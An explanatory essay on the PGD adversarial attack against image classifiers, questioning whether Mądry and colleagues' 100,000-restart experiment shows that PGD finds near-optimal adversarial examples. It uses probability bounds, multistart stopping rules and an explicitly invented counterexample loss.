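# Do clustered losses across random restarts show that PGD finds near-optimal adversarial examples?

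## How PGD searches for adversarial examples, and why it is restarted

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In an example from the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), adding noise too faint for the human eye to a photograph of a pig makes a network label it an airliner. Random noise seldom has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the alteration.

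Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for adversarial examples. It starts at a random point near the original image and moves towards higher loss, which means worse performance by the network. The search can stop at a peak that is not the highest, so researchers repeat it from new random points. In 2017, a group at MIT ran as many as 100,000 such restarts around single images and found that they ended at nearly the same loss. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. How strongly the result supports that conjecture depends first on how the search works.

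### The inner maximization

An image classifier with parameters θ takes an image x and assigns a probability to each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to y. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

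The attacker may only add a perturbation δ from an allowed set S. S is usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a box containing every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The customary ε for MNIST is 0.3, so the box has 784 dimensions and is 0.6 wide in each. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

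Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

and call it the inner maximization, because in their formulation it sits inside a second problem, the choice of θ.

For a linear model, the task has an exact solution. If the model's score is the weighted sum wᵀx, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights averaging 0.01 in absolute value and ε = 0.3, the score changes by about 2.35, although each pixel moves by only 0.3.

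Deep networks have no such formula, because their loss is not a concave function of the pixels. A concave function is shaped like a single dome, so any local maximum, a point where no small allowed move raises the function, is also the highest point. A network with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, is linear only in pieces. At the border between two pieces, some units switch on or off and the gradient changes, so brightening a pixel may raise the loss on one side of the border and lower it on the other. The loss can therefore have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can stop at a local maximum even when the box contains a higher one.

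### One run of PGD

The cheapest response is to pretend that the loss is linear throughout the box. That gives the fast gradient sign method, a single jump of size ε in every pixel. PGD takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The method increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. The MIT group published an attack script, *pgd_attack.py*, with its MNIST network, and the script implements the method as follows.

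1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε, all values being equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Discard the sizes of the gradient's entries, keep their signs, and move each pixel up or down by α.
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value. For a box, this clipping is the whole of the projection.
5. Clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
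6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and return the last image.

Step 3 applies the solution for the linear model on a small scale. If the loss were linear over a distance α, no other move within that distance would raise it more. The step size is also easy to choose, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves equally far whether the slope is steep or almost flat. However, the steps do not shrink near a peak, so a run can step back and forth over it, and the script returns the last image even if an earlier one had a higher loss. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the fixed step size to end many runs early without weakening the attack. Without early stopping, according to the same paper, a strong attack may have to allow for thousands of iterations.

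### How far forty steps reach

The original MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel's value can move at most 0.4 in one run, which is less than the ball's width of 0.6.

A mid-grey pixel of value 0.50 may range from 0.20 to 0.80, and a random start might put it at 0.71. If brightening raises the loss, the pixel reaches 0.80 after nine steps of 0.01 and clipping holds it there. If darkening raises the loss, forty steps bring it down only to 0.31, which is 0.11 short of the edge. A given edge of the range is out of reach from a third of random starts. A hundred steps of the same size could move the pixel by 1.0, enough to cross the range from any start. In the final version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues allowed for this in a separate set of 100-step attacks with a step size of 2.5·ε/100. The total travel is then 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the full width of 2ε and leaves some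 distance for movement along the boundary.

In practice, the shortfall on MNIST is milder than the grey pixel example suggests, because step 5 in the script keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A black pixel can only brighten and a white one can only darken, so each has 0.3 of room, which forty steps can cover. Only pixels with original values between 0.1 and 0.9 have more than 0.4 of room, and most of an MNIST image is black background. However, a pixel moves the full 0.4 only if its gradient never changes sign along the way. The group's training attack on CIFAR-10 had a similar gap, since its seven steps of 2 could cover at most 14 in a ball 16 wide.

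### Restarts and basins of attraction

PGD is deterministic apart from its random starting point, so a second run adds information only if it starts somewhere else. A random restart is another run from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the best result. In most papers, "20 restarts" means 20 runs in total, including the first. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) gives the usual rationale, which is that nonlinear activations make the problem non-convex, and the initial random displacement is an attempt to keep the optimizer from getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

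Whether the attempt succeeds depends on basins of attraction. The basin of a local maximum is the set of starting points from which PGD ends at that maximum. Since starting points are drawn uniformly from the ball, the chance that one restart finds a given maximum equals the share of the ball's volume that its basin fills. A higher maximum does not necessarily have a larger basin. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, which can vary over a range 0.6 wide. A broad hill with a peak loss of 1 covers a width of 0.57, and a spike with a peak loss of 4 covers the remaining 0.03. On average, 19 in 20 restarts will end at the top of the hill with the same loss, and their agreement does not reveal that the spike exists.

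*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, similarly distinguishes the height of a local optimum that PGD finds from the width of the region around it. The optimum with the widest region may or may not have the highest loss. The same problem is familiar in general optimization, where *Stochastic global optimization of continuous functions via random walks on Grassmannians* (2026) calls an extreme value confined to a tiny set "a blind spot for random sampling".

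A basin also depends on the attack's settings. A larger step can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, and a longer run can reach a maximum that a shorter run would not. Restarts that all use the same step size and number of steps therefore sample only the end points of that configuration, which may not include every maximum of the loss.

### From loss to misclassification

An attacker wants a wrong answer, but PGD maximizes the loss instead because correctness changes abruptly at the decision boundary and is constant everywhere else, so it gives no useful gradient. With ten classes, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, a low enough cross-entropy loss guarantees that the answer is right, and a high enough loss guarantees that it is wrong. At intermediate losses, the answer can be either.

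A loss of L means that the network gives the correct class probability e⁻ᴸ. If L is below ln 2, about 0.69, that probability is more than one half, so the network classifies the input correctly. If L is above ln 10, about 2.30, the correct class has probability less than one tenth. The other nine classes then share more than nine tenths, so at least one of them has probability more than one tenth and the network misclassifies the input. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) marks this upper threshold on its histograms of restart losses.

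When the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30, an attack may succeed or fail, and a failed attack can have a higher loss than a successful one. At a loss of 1.2, the correct class has probability 0.30, so the attack succeeds if another class has probability 0.60. At a loss of 2.0, the correct class has probability only 0.135, but the attack still fails if the other nine classes split the rest evenly, because each gets only 0.096.

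This affects what "keeping the best run" means. The tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* from SecML-Torch, a software library for attacks on models, shows two procedures. One computes accuracy across all the runs, and the other keeps the example with the highest cross-entropy for each image. In the middle band, the second procedure can discard a successful attack in favour of an unsuccessful one with a higher loss. The thresholds also mean that runs with similar final losses can differ in whether they fool the network. This can happen with losses of 1.2 and 1.3, whereas runs that reach 50 and 60 both fool the network despite the larger gap.

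### Robust accuracy and what restarts add to it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Computing its true value would require finding the worst allowed perturbation for every input. PGD may miss that perturbation, so an image that survives PGD may still have an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues note that any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true value, and that the bound may be arbitrarily loose. If the attacker counts an image as misclassified once any run has fooled the network, further restarts can lower the bound but never raise it.

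This matters most for adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training chooses θ to minimize the average of the inner maximum over the training data, instead of the average ordinary loss. For each batch of images, PGD computes perturbations against the current θ, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

PGD hardly needs restarts on a network without adversarial training. In the SecML-Torch tutorial, a single 20-step run reduced accuracy on 20 CIFAR-10 images to zero. Mądry and colleagues found that both longer runs and more runs lowered the measured robust accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network.

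| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty short runs lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and one longer run lowered it by 1.4, but the twenty runs used 800 gradient computations per image and the longer run used 100. *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a public contest by the same group, shows a similar gain on its leaderboard. A single 100-step run left accuracy at 92.52%, and 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%. The difference is 290 of the 10,000 test images, so where PGD starts matters for a few images in every hundred.

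The effect also appears on datasets other than MNIST. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher attack success with three random starts per image on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, although the extra starts did not change how the two model designs it studies compared. Extra steps can also matter less for comparing models than for judging a single image. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 42 image encoders by how much they deteriorate between a 10-step attack and a much longer one, with five restarts throughout. The ranking was almost the same whether the longer attack took 200 steps or 500 (a rank correlation of 0.996). The attack can still succeed at 500 steps on images where it failed at 200, and the paper separately measures how often this happens.

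## The original restart experiment and the claim built on it

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points, the runs ended at many local maxima, spread widely apart but with nearly equal losses. The group concluded that the inner maximization is tractable, "at least from the perspective of first-order methods", meaning methods that use only loss values and gradients. Earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable, as it appears to be in theory, and had instead used the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method.

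### Ten images, two million runs

The group took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. Around each image, it drew 100,000 starting points uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball, ran PGD from each until the loss stopped rising, and recorded the final loss. It did this for a network with standard training and an adversarially trained one. The two million runs produced 20 histograms but covered only ten images.

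The paper's main MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With standard training, it classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but a single gradient-sign step cut that to 6.4%. The adversarially trained version scored 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% after the same step. For CIFAR-10, the paper used a ResNet and a variant ten times as wide. It does not state ε beside the restart figures, but its main experiments use the customary values.

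In the June 2017 version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues plotted 200 restarts per image and reported that they had checked about 100,000. They plotted all 100,000 in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2018 and in the final version of September 2019.

### Fast plateaus and clustered losses

In a separate figure, the group traced 20 runs of 100 steps on one image for each combination of dataset and training method. The loss rose similarly from every start and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were "fairly clustered, especially on CIFAR10", which implies that they were less clustered on MNIST. With 100,000 restarts, the final losses on both datasets were concentrated, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues compared this clustering to the folk belief that ordinary training works because the many local minima of the training loss have similar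 values.

The scales of the plots matter as much as their shapes. These are the ranges of the labelled loss axes:

| Network | 20 traced runs | 100,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0 to 150 | 0 to 160 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1 to 5 | 0 to 160 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0 to 80 | 0 to 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 100 |

The histograms have a logarithmic vertical axis, which helps the paper's case because it makes small counts visible. On an ordinary axis, a bar for ten runs out of 100,000 would be too short to see. On a logarithmic axis that starts at one run, it is a fifth as tall as a bar for all 100,000. A few runs that ended tens of units higher than the rest would have been visible, so their absence is a real finding.

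The horizontal axis is much less informative. With ten classes, an image can only change from correctly classified to misclassified at a loss between 0.69 and 2.30. The axis runs to 160, so this range takes up 1% of it, or a third of a millimetre in a panel three centimetres wide. Final losses of 1 and 4 would look almost identical on this axis, although the network may correctly classify an image with a loss of 1 and certainly misclassifies one with a loss of 4.

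This hardly matters on the standard networks. A loss of 100 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the attack has succeeded whether or not another run would have reached 120. Agreement between runs matters on the adversarially trained networks, where the attack may fail. Their losses are low, and a wide axis squeezes low losses together.

In the panel for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the losses fall between 0.2 and 0.3. This leaves the correct class with a probability of 74% to 82%, so all 20 attacks on that image failed. The runs agree closely, but calling the image robust requires that they didn't all miss a higher peak. A peak with a loss of 3 would be enough to fool the network. That is ten times the highest loss in the panel, but only 3% of the way along the histograms' axis.

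### Restarts changed the verdict on hundreds of images

Differences of this size occur in the group's own accuracy figures. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, using twenty runs instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps per run and by 2.5 points with 100. These drops are better compared with the number of errors the attack adds than with the whole test set, next to which they look small. Measured from the accuracy of 98.8% on clean images, one 40-step run added errors on 5.6% of the test set, while twenty runs added errors on 8.4%, which is 50% more. With 100 steps, the added errors rose from 7.0% to 9.5%, an increase of more than a third.

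The first comparison involves about 280 of the 10,000 test images. On each of them, one run failed and another succeeded, so the final losses cannot have been equal for practical purposes. This is consistent with the histograms, because losses that differ by one or two units can still be concentrated on a scale of 160. But we can't tell whether a particular image is safe just from knowing that its losses are "concentrated".

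### Did the runs end in different places?

The runs would have reached equal losses if they had all converged to the same local maximum. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues measured the distances and angles between all pairs of end points. The distances were close to those between two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90°.

For MNIST, two independent, uniformly random values between −ε and ε have a mean squared difference of 2ε²/3. Over 784 pixels with ε = 0.3, this adds up to 47, so the expected distance is about 6.9. Two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions would likewise have an angle near 90° between them. On a linear model with a single score, by contrast, long enough runs would all reach the same corner of the box, and the distance between them would be zero.

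However, random starts alone can produce such distances. Because the sign of zero is zero, a pixel whose gradient is zero throughout a run of the group's script, *pgd_attack.py*, keeps its random starting value, apart from clipping to the valid range. The same holds for Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, which also starts from uniform noise and uses only the sign of the gradient. Two runs could therefore reach the same values on every pixel that affects the loss and still end far apart, because the other pixels kept their random starting values.

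Zero gradients are quite likely on one of the networks in question. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to threshold its input pixels, and below a threshold a small change in brightness has no effect. (In 2019 they suspected the same filters of masking the gradient from attacks bounded in ℓ2 norm.)

To estimate how much of the measurements inert pixels could explain, suppose that a share s of the pixels keep their random starting values, while every run pushes the rest to the same edges of the box. All runs have then found the same solution. If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the distance between two end points is about 6.9·√s, and the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations is (1 − s)/(1 − s + s/3).

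| Share of inert pixels | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0° |
| 50% | 4.9 | 41° |
| 90% | 6.5 | 76° |
| 95% | 6.7 | 82° |
| 100% | 6.9 | 90° |

The distance is a poor test because it looks nearly random once most pixels are inert. The angle is a stricter test, since inert pixels alone would bring it close to 90° only if they made up almost the entire image. Inert pixels therefore probably account for only part of the separation.

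The two measurements together also indicate roughly where the runs stopped. If two perturbations are equally long and at right angles, each one's length is the distance between them divided by √2, or about 4.9 here. A run that pushes every pixel to an edge of its allowed range ends in a corner of the box, 8.4 from the original image. Two such perturbations at right angles would be 11.9 apart, or 1.7 times the distance between random points. Taken literally, then, the measurements imply that many pixels ended well inside their allowed range. This inference is rough, because Mądry and colleagues described their results only as "close to" the random values. It is consistent with pixels that never moved and with pixels that kept stepping back and forth.

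The best evidence that the end points are distinct is the loss along the straight lines between them. Along each line the loss was convex and lower by a constant factor in the middle, though still well above the loss at a random point. If the end points differed only in pixels that don't affect the output, or lay on the same flat plateau, the loss would stay constant from one to the other. The end points therefore differ in ways that affect the network's output.

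However, a dip along a straight line does not prove that two peaks are separate. A curved ridge could connect them at full height, as on a horseshoe-shaped hill with low ground between its tips. The endpoints might not even be peaks, since two points halfway up opposite sides of a valley would give the same profile.

Mądry and colleagues also found that some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they pointed partly against the steepest direction there. The overall correlation with that gradient weakened as perturbations grew. The group took this as evidence that a then-recent account, in which adversarial examples fill a linear subspace, leaves out much of their variety.

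### Are the end points maxima?

Mądry and colleagues called the end points local maxima because the loss had stopped rising. That is weak evidence, because the loss can also stay constant when a run steps back and forth over a ridge with a large gradient on both sides.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a more direct check, the First-Order Stationary Condition or FOSC. Write f for the loss, x⁰ for the original image and xᵏ for the image after k steps. The measure is

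c(xᵏ) = max ⟨x − xᵏ, ∇f(xᵏ)⟩ over all x in the box

 = ε‖∇f(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, ∇f(xᵏ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the sum of pixel-by-pixel products, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values. Each pixel contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss. For example, if ε = 0.3 and a pixel with a gradient of 2 is 0.1 above its original value, it can move up another 0.2 and contributes 0.4. If its gradient were −2, it could move down 0.4 and would contribute 0.8. If the loss were linear, the total would be the amount an attacker could add to it by moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss.

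The measure is never negative. It is zero when every pixel either has no gradient or is already at the limit of its allowed range in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss is smooth, the measure must be zero at a local maximum, but it can also be zero elsewhere, because the gradient vanishes at saddle points and interior local minima too.

Mądry and colleagues did not report such a measure for their restarts. Wang and colleagues' results show why the loss is a poor substitute. They adversarially trained 8-layer networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different PGD step size, and examined the attacks from the last round of training. The step sizes that gave the most robust networks also gave FOSC values closer to zero, while the loss distributions were almost the same across step sizes. In another test, they followed PGD on 20 images. FOSC fell consistently towards zero over the steps,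 while the loss settled at a different level for each image.

During standard adversarial training, many runs ended with an FOSC well above zero. With 10 steps of ε/4, less than 30% of FOSC values were between 0 and 0.1 in the later stages of training. A value of 0.1 is negligible on a loss axis that runs to 160, but it is as large as the whole labelled range in the CIFAR-10 panel where 20 runs ended at similar losses. The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues used a different network and only ten steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues continued each restart until the loss levelled off. The end points that Mądry and colleagues reached are probably closer to stationary, but no published measurement confirms this.

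A positive FOSC value can have more than one cause. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a variant of adversarial training, considers an image with a single pixel. If all steps point the same way and the run is long enough, the pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range and FOSC is zero. The paper therefore attributes a positive value to steps that did not all point the same way, which it links to a rugged loss surface. This argument assumes that the steps add up to more than ε, which is enough when the run starts from the original image. From a random start, the pixel may have to travel almost 2ε, so a short run can end with a positive value even on a smooth surface.

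A FOSC of zero at every end point would guarantee that the end points are near-optimal if the loss were concave over the whole box, but not in general. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so no point in the box could exceed the current loss by more than c(xᵏ). Wang and colleagues assume a strong form of concavity within the box in their convergence proof. The restart experiment is evidence against that assumption, because a concave function cannot dip between two points of equal height. Without concavity, FOSC measures only how close a run is to converging on its own local maximum.

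### From an observation to a universal adversary

Mądry and colleagues drew conclusions of different strengths from the restarts. The weakest is loss concentration. For ten images, PGD from random starts ended at similar losses, without extreme outliers on the plotted scale. This describes only what PGD found, and it can be true whatever the losses are elsewhere in the box.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that as long as an attacker uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, "it will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They therefore called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order approaches. The conjecture extends to attacks nobody had tried, with other step sizes, starting points or update rules.

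Near-optimality is an even stronger claim, because it concerns the true maximum and not only what gradient methods can reach. In the ICLR version, Mądry and colleagues wrote that PGD is very efficient at "reliably producing examples of (near) maximal loss". If that is true, the first-order conjecture follows, because no attack can find a much higher loss. But the conjecture does not imply near-optimality, since the loss could have a tall, narrow spike that no gradient method ever finds.

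If the true inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation fools the network. A small value of PGD's best loss guarantees this only if PGD comes close to the maximum. Under the first-order conjecture alone, the guarantee covers attackers who rely on gradients. Mądry and colleagues promised a guarantee against "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the abstract of the ICLR version, but wrote "any adversary" in the abstract of the 2019 version.

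The conjecture also leaves "PGD" and "significantly better" undefined. If "PGD" means a single 40-step run, the group's own table contains a better first-order attack, 20 runs of 100 steps, which lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points. The conjecture is plausible only for PGD with many steps and restarts, and Mądry and colleagues did not specify how many. As for "significantly better", a rise in loss from 2 to 2.5 is trivial next to a range of 160, but it can turn a failed attack into a successful one. An opponent of the conjecture could therefore cite a drop of a few points in accuracy, and a defender could reply that the losses had barely changed.

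As further support, the group argued that networks trained to withstand PGD also withstood a wide range of other attacks. On the MNIST network, a 40-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function, which directly compares the scores of correct and incorrect classes, left accuracy at 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary PGD. A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, was slightly more effective than PGD and lowered accuracy to 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% under a 30-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks were much less effective.

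The white-box attacks, which had full access to the network, changed the objective or the number of steps but kept the same kind of search. The group maximized the Carlini-Wagner loss with PGD too, and the fast gradient sign method is PGD with one large step. If that kind of search misses some adversarial examples, all of these attacks may miss them. By the time of the ICLR version, the group had also received about fifteen submissions from outsiders to its public MNIST contest. The best left accuracy at roughly 93%, but it was a black-box attack, without access to the network's gradients, so it is weak evidence of what a better gradient method could do.

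### The caveat and the comparison with cryptography

From the first version of their paper on, Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". They argued that such maxima appear to be hard to find with first-order methods, since even a large number of restarts had not found one. How much a given number of failed restarts can prove is a matter of probability that depends on how large the basins of such maxima are.

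The group used an analogy with cryptography to explain why hard-to-find maxima might be harmless. Someone with unlimited time could read an encrypted message by trying every key, so modern cryptography assumes an attacker who can solve only problems that need at most polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Similarly, a network could count as secure even if adversarial examples exist, as long as no realistic attacker can find them.

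The group instead limited attackers by the information they use. It explained that researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough to set the limit by running time, and that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimization problems in the field. It therefore believed that attacks based on first-order information are "in some sense, universal for the current practice of deep learning".

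This makes the comparison with cryptography loose. A time limit in cryptography applies to every algorithm, including those that nobody has invented yet, whereas a limit on information excludes some attacks even if they take seconds, such as studying the network's weights or only querying its decisions. Cryptographers trust a cipher after many people have attacked it by many different methods. Within the class of attacks that the information limit allows, the evidence for hardness came from 100,000 restarts of one algorithm.

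## What a sample of restarts can and cannot prove

If 100,000 restarts around one image all end at similar losses, then only a small fraction of starting points can lead PGD to a much higher loss. We can bound that fraction with simple probability, but the restarts give no information about how high that loss might be.

### The share of starts that lead higher

Suppose that PGD reaches a clearly higher loss from a share p of the starting points. This p is also the share of the box's volume that those points fill. One restart misses them with probability 1 − p, and N independent restarts all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If we rule out every p for which N misses in a row would have a probability below 5%, we can be 95% confident that

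p < 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For more than about 20 restarts, this limit is close to 3/N.

Suppose PGD reaches a certain maximum only if k particular pixels all start in the correct half of their range. Each pixel does so with probability one half, so the maximum's basin of attraction fills 2⁻ᵏ of the box.

| Restarts, none of them better | Limit on the share of starts that lead higher | Largest k with a 95% chance of discovery |
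|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 15 |

Going from 200 restarts to 100,000 extends the search only to maxima that depend on nine more pixels, because each further pixel doubles the number of restarts needed. A basin that depends on 30 pixels contains about one in a billion of the possible starting points. With 100,000 restarts, the chance of finding it is roughly 1 in 10,000, and a 95% chance would take 3.2 billion restarts. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a maximum that depends on 30 of them is plausible.

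Random restarts can miss a basin even if it is wide in every dimension. In 784 dimensions, a box-shaped basin that spans 98% of every pixel's range fills only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about one part in 7.6 million, so 100,000 restarts would miss it about 99 times out of 100. Mądry and colleagues allowed for "isolated maxima" that their restarts had not found. Those maxima could have basins that extend almost across the whole box.

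The limit is still useful when an attacker can only run the same PGD from random starts. Such an attacker would need more than 33,000 restarts on average to do better, though given the scale of the histograms, this means better by tens of units of loss.

### From five images to a test set

Running more restarts on one image does not show what happens on other images. For a claim about a whole dataset, the sample size is the number of images, which was five each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The same formula applies if p stands for the share of images on which restarts would produce outliers. With no outliers on any of the five images, p could still be as high as 45%, assuming the images were drawn at random from the test set.

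A small sample of images could realistically miss rare exceptions. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, running PGD twenty times instead of once changed the result for about 280 of the 10,000 test images. A random sample of five images would include none of these about 87% of the time.

The group would have needed 299 images without an exception to bring the limit below 1%. It had the computing time for many more, since it spent 500,000 runs on each network. For a claim about robust accuracy, it would have been better to use those runs for 100 restarts on each of 5,000 images. The limit across images, again without an exception, would then have been 0.06%, although the limit on the share of starts for each image would have risen from 0.003% to 3%.

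### How many maxima remain unseen

How often runs end at the same maximum is evidence about the maxima that no run has reached. If 100 runs end at only three maxima, any fourth one probably has a small basin. If they end at 100 different maxima, there are probably many more.

The share of the box that belongs to unseen basins is roughly the number of maxima reached exactly once, divided by the number of runs. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited in part to Alan Turing. If we remove one run from the sample, its maximum is new to the remaining runs only if none of them reached it. The share of runs for which this is true therefore estimates how often another run would find a new maximum.

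Optimization researchers call the method of restarting a local search from uniformly random points "multistart". In 1985, Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, worked out when to stop it. They treated each run as a draw from a lottery in which the probability of each local optimum equals the relative volume of its basin. Before any runs, they took every possible number of optima to be equally likely, and likewise every way of dividing the volume among them. After n runs that have reached w different optima, their formulas give:

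- an expected total of w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2) optima
- a probability of w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)) that the next run reaches a new one
- an expected share of w/(n − 1) of all optima still unfound

They say the last figure is also, "loosely speaking", the chance that the best optimum is among the missing ones. This assumes that an optimum's height is unrelated to the size of its basin.

In their example, eight runs reach one optimum five times, another twice and a third once. The expected total is then seven, the next run has a 21% chance of finding a new optimum, and the chance that the best one is still missing is 43%. The simpler Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is one in eight. For 100,000 runs, the formulas give these values:

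| Different maxima reached | Expected total | Chance that the next run finds a new one | Share of maxima still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 90,000 | 900,000 | 81% | 90% |
| 99,000 | 9.9 million | 98% | 99% |

One of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rules is to stop when the expected total number of maxima rounds to the number already found. Under this rule, a search can stop after 100,000 runs only if it has found at most 222 different maxima.

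If every run ends at a different maximum, their formulas do not apply, because they require n to exceed w by more than two. The birthday problem still gives a lower bound on the number of maxima, K. The 100,000 runs form about five billion pairs, so if all basins are equally large, we expect five billion divided by K pairs to share a maximum. If no pair does, we can be 95% confident that K is above 1.7 billion. Unequal basins make shared maxima more likely, so K would have to be even larger. The sample would then contain at most 0.006% of all maxima.

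Mądry and colleagues did not publish a count of different maxima, but their end points were so far apart that few were likely to be repeats. The restarts therefore probably reached only a tiny share of the maxima.

The observation that losses are concentrated still holds. The limit on p depends on the share of starts that lead to a higher loss, regardless of how many maxima there are. Similarly, a survey of 100,000 people can establish what incomes are typical in a country even though it leaves out almost everyone, but it is a poor way to find the richest person.

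### A loss on which clustered restarts miss the maximum

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. An image has 784 grey pixels, and the attacker can change each one by up to ε = 0.3, up or down. The loss is a sum of 784 terms, one for each pixel. Each term depends only on t, the pixel's change divided by ε, which runs from −1 to 1. The term is 0.010·t² when t is positive and 0.006·t² when t is negative. A pixel therefore adds 0.010 to the loss at its brightest allowed value, 0.006 at its darkest, and nothing if it is unchanged.

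The loss rises from the middle toward both edges, so PGD moves each pixel to the edge on the side where it started. Half of all starting values lead to each edge, so the final loss is the sum of 784 independent terms, one per pixel, that each take one of two values with equal probability. Each term has a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so the final loss has a mean of 784 × 0.008 = 6.27 and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.002 = 0.056.

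The restarts therefore reach similar losses, and the best of 100,000 would typically have a loss of about 6.5. But if every pixel is at its bright edge, the loss is 7.84, which is 28 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that a given restart ends there is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

The example also reproduces most of what Mądry and colleagues found about the geometry of the end points:

- Any two end points typically differ on about half the pixels, and the angle between them is usually within a few degrees of 90°.
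- Halfway along the line between two end points, the loss falls to about 3.14, which is half its value at the ends. This is still above 2.09, the average loss at a random point in the box.
- The distance between end points is 11.9, compared with 6.9 for random points. If each pixel's two peaks were at changes of ±0.17 instead of at the edges, the distance would be 6.9 too, and the losses would still cluster.

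A convergence test would not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues' first-order stationary condition equals zero at every end point, including the worst one, where every pixel is at its darkest allowed value and the loss is only 4.70.

In this example, all 2⁷⁸⁴ maxima, including the highest, have basins of the same size and shape. Restarts miss the highest one because mediocre maxima vastly outnumber it.

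The gap can also decide whether an attack succeeds. A classifier with ten classes is certainly wrong when its loss is above 2.30, but may still be right when it is lower. If we divide the whole loss by three, the restarts cluster around 2.09 and the maximum is 2.61. Fewer than one start in 10²⁸ would end above 2.30.

#### Other first-order attacks would find it

An attacker could reach this maximum of 7.84 with two gradient computations, one with every pixel at its bright edge and one with every pixel at its dark edge. The attacker then moves each pixel to the edge where the slope is steeper, which in this example is always the edge with the higher loss. With 40 steps per run, the 100,000 restarts would use four million gradient computations and still stop at about 6.5.

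This attack uses only gradients, so it is first-order. The example therefore shows that clustered losses imply neither that PGD's best result is near-optimal nor that the weaker first-order conjecture is true. Mądry and colleagues argued that maxima missed by many restarts must be hard to find with first-order methods. In this example, the maximum is hard to find with random restarts but not with this attack.

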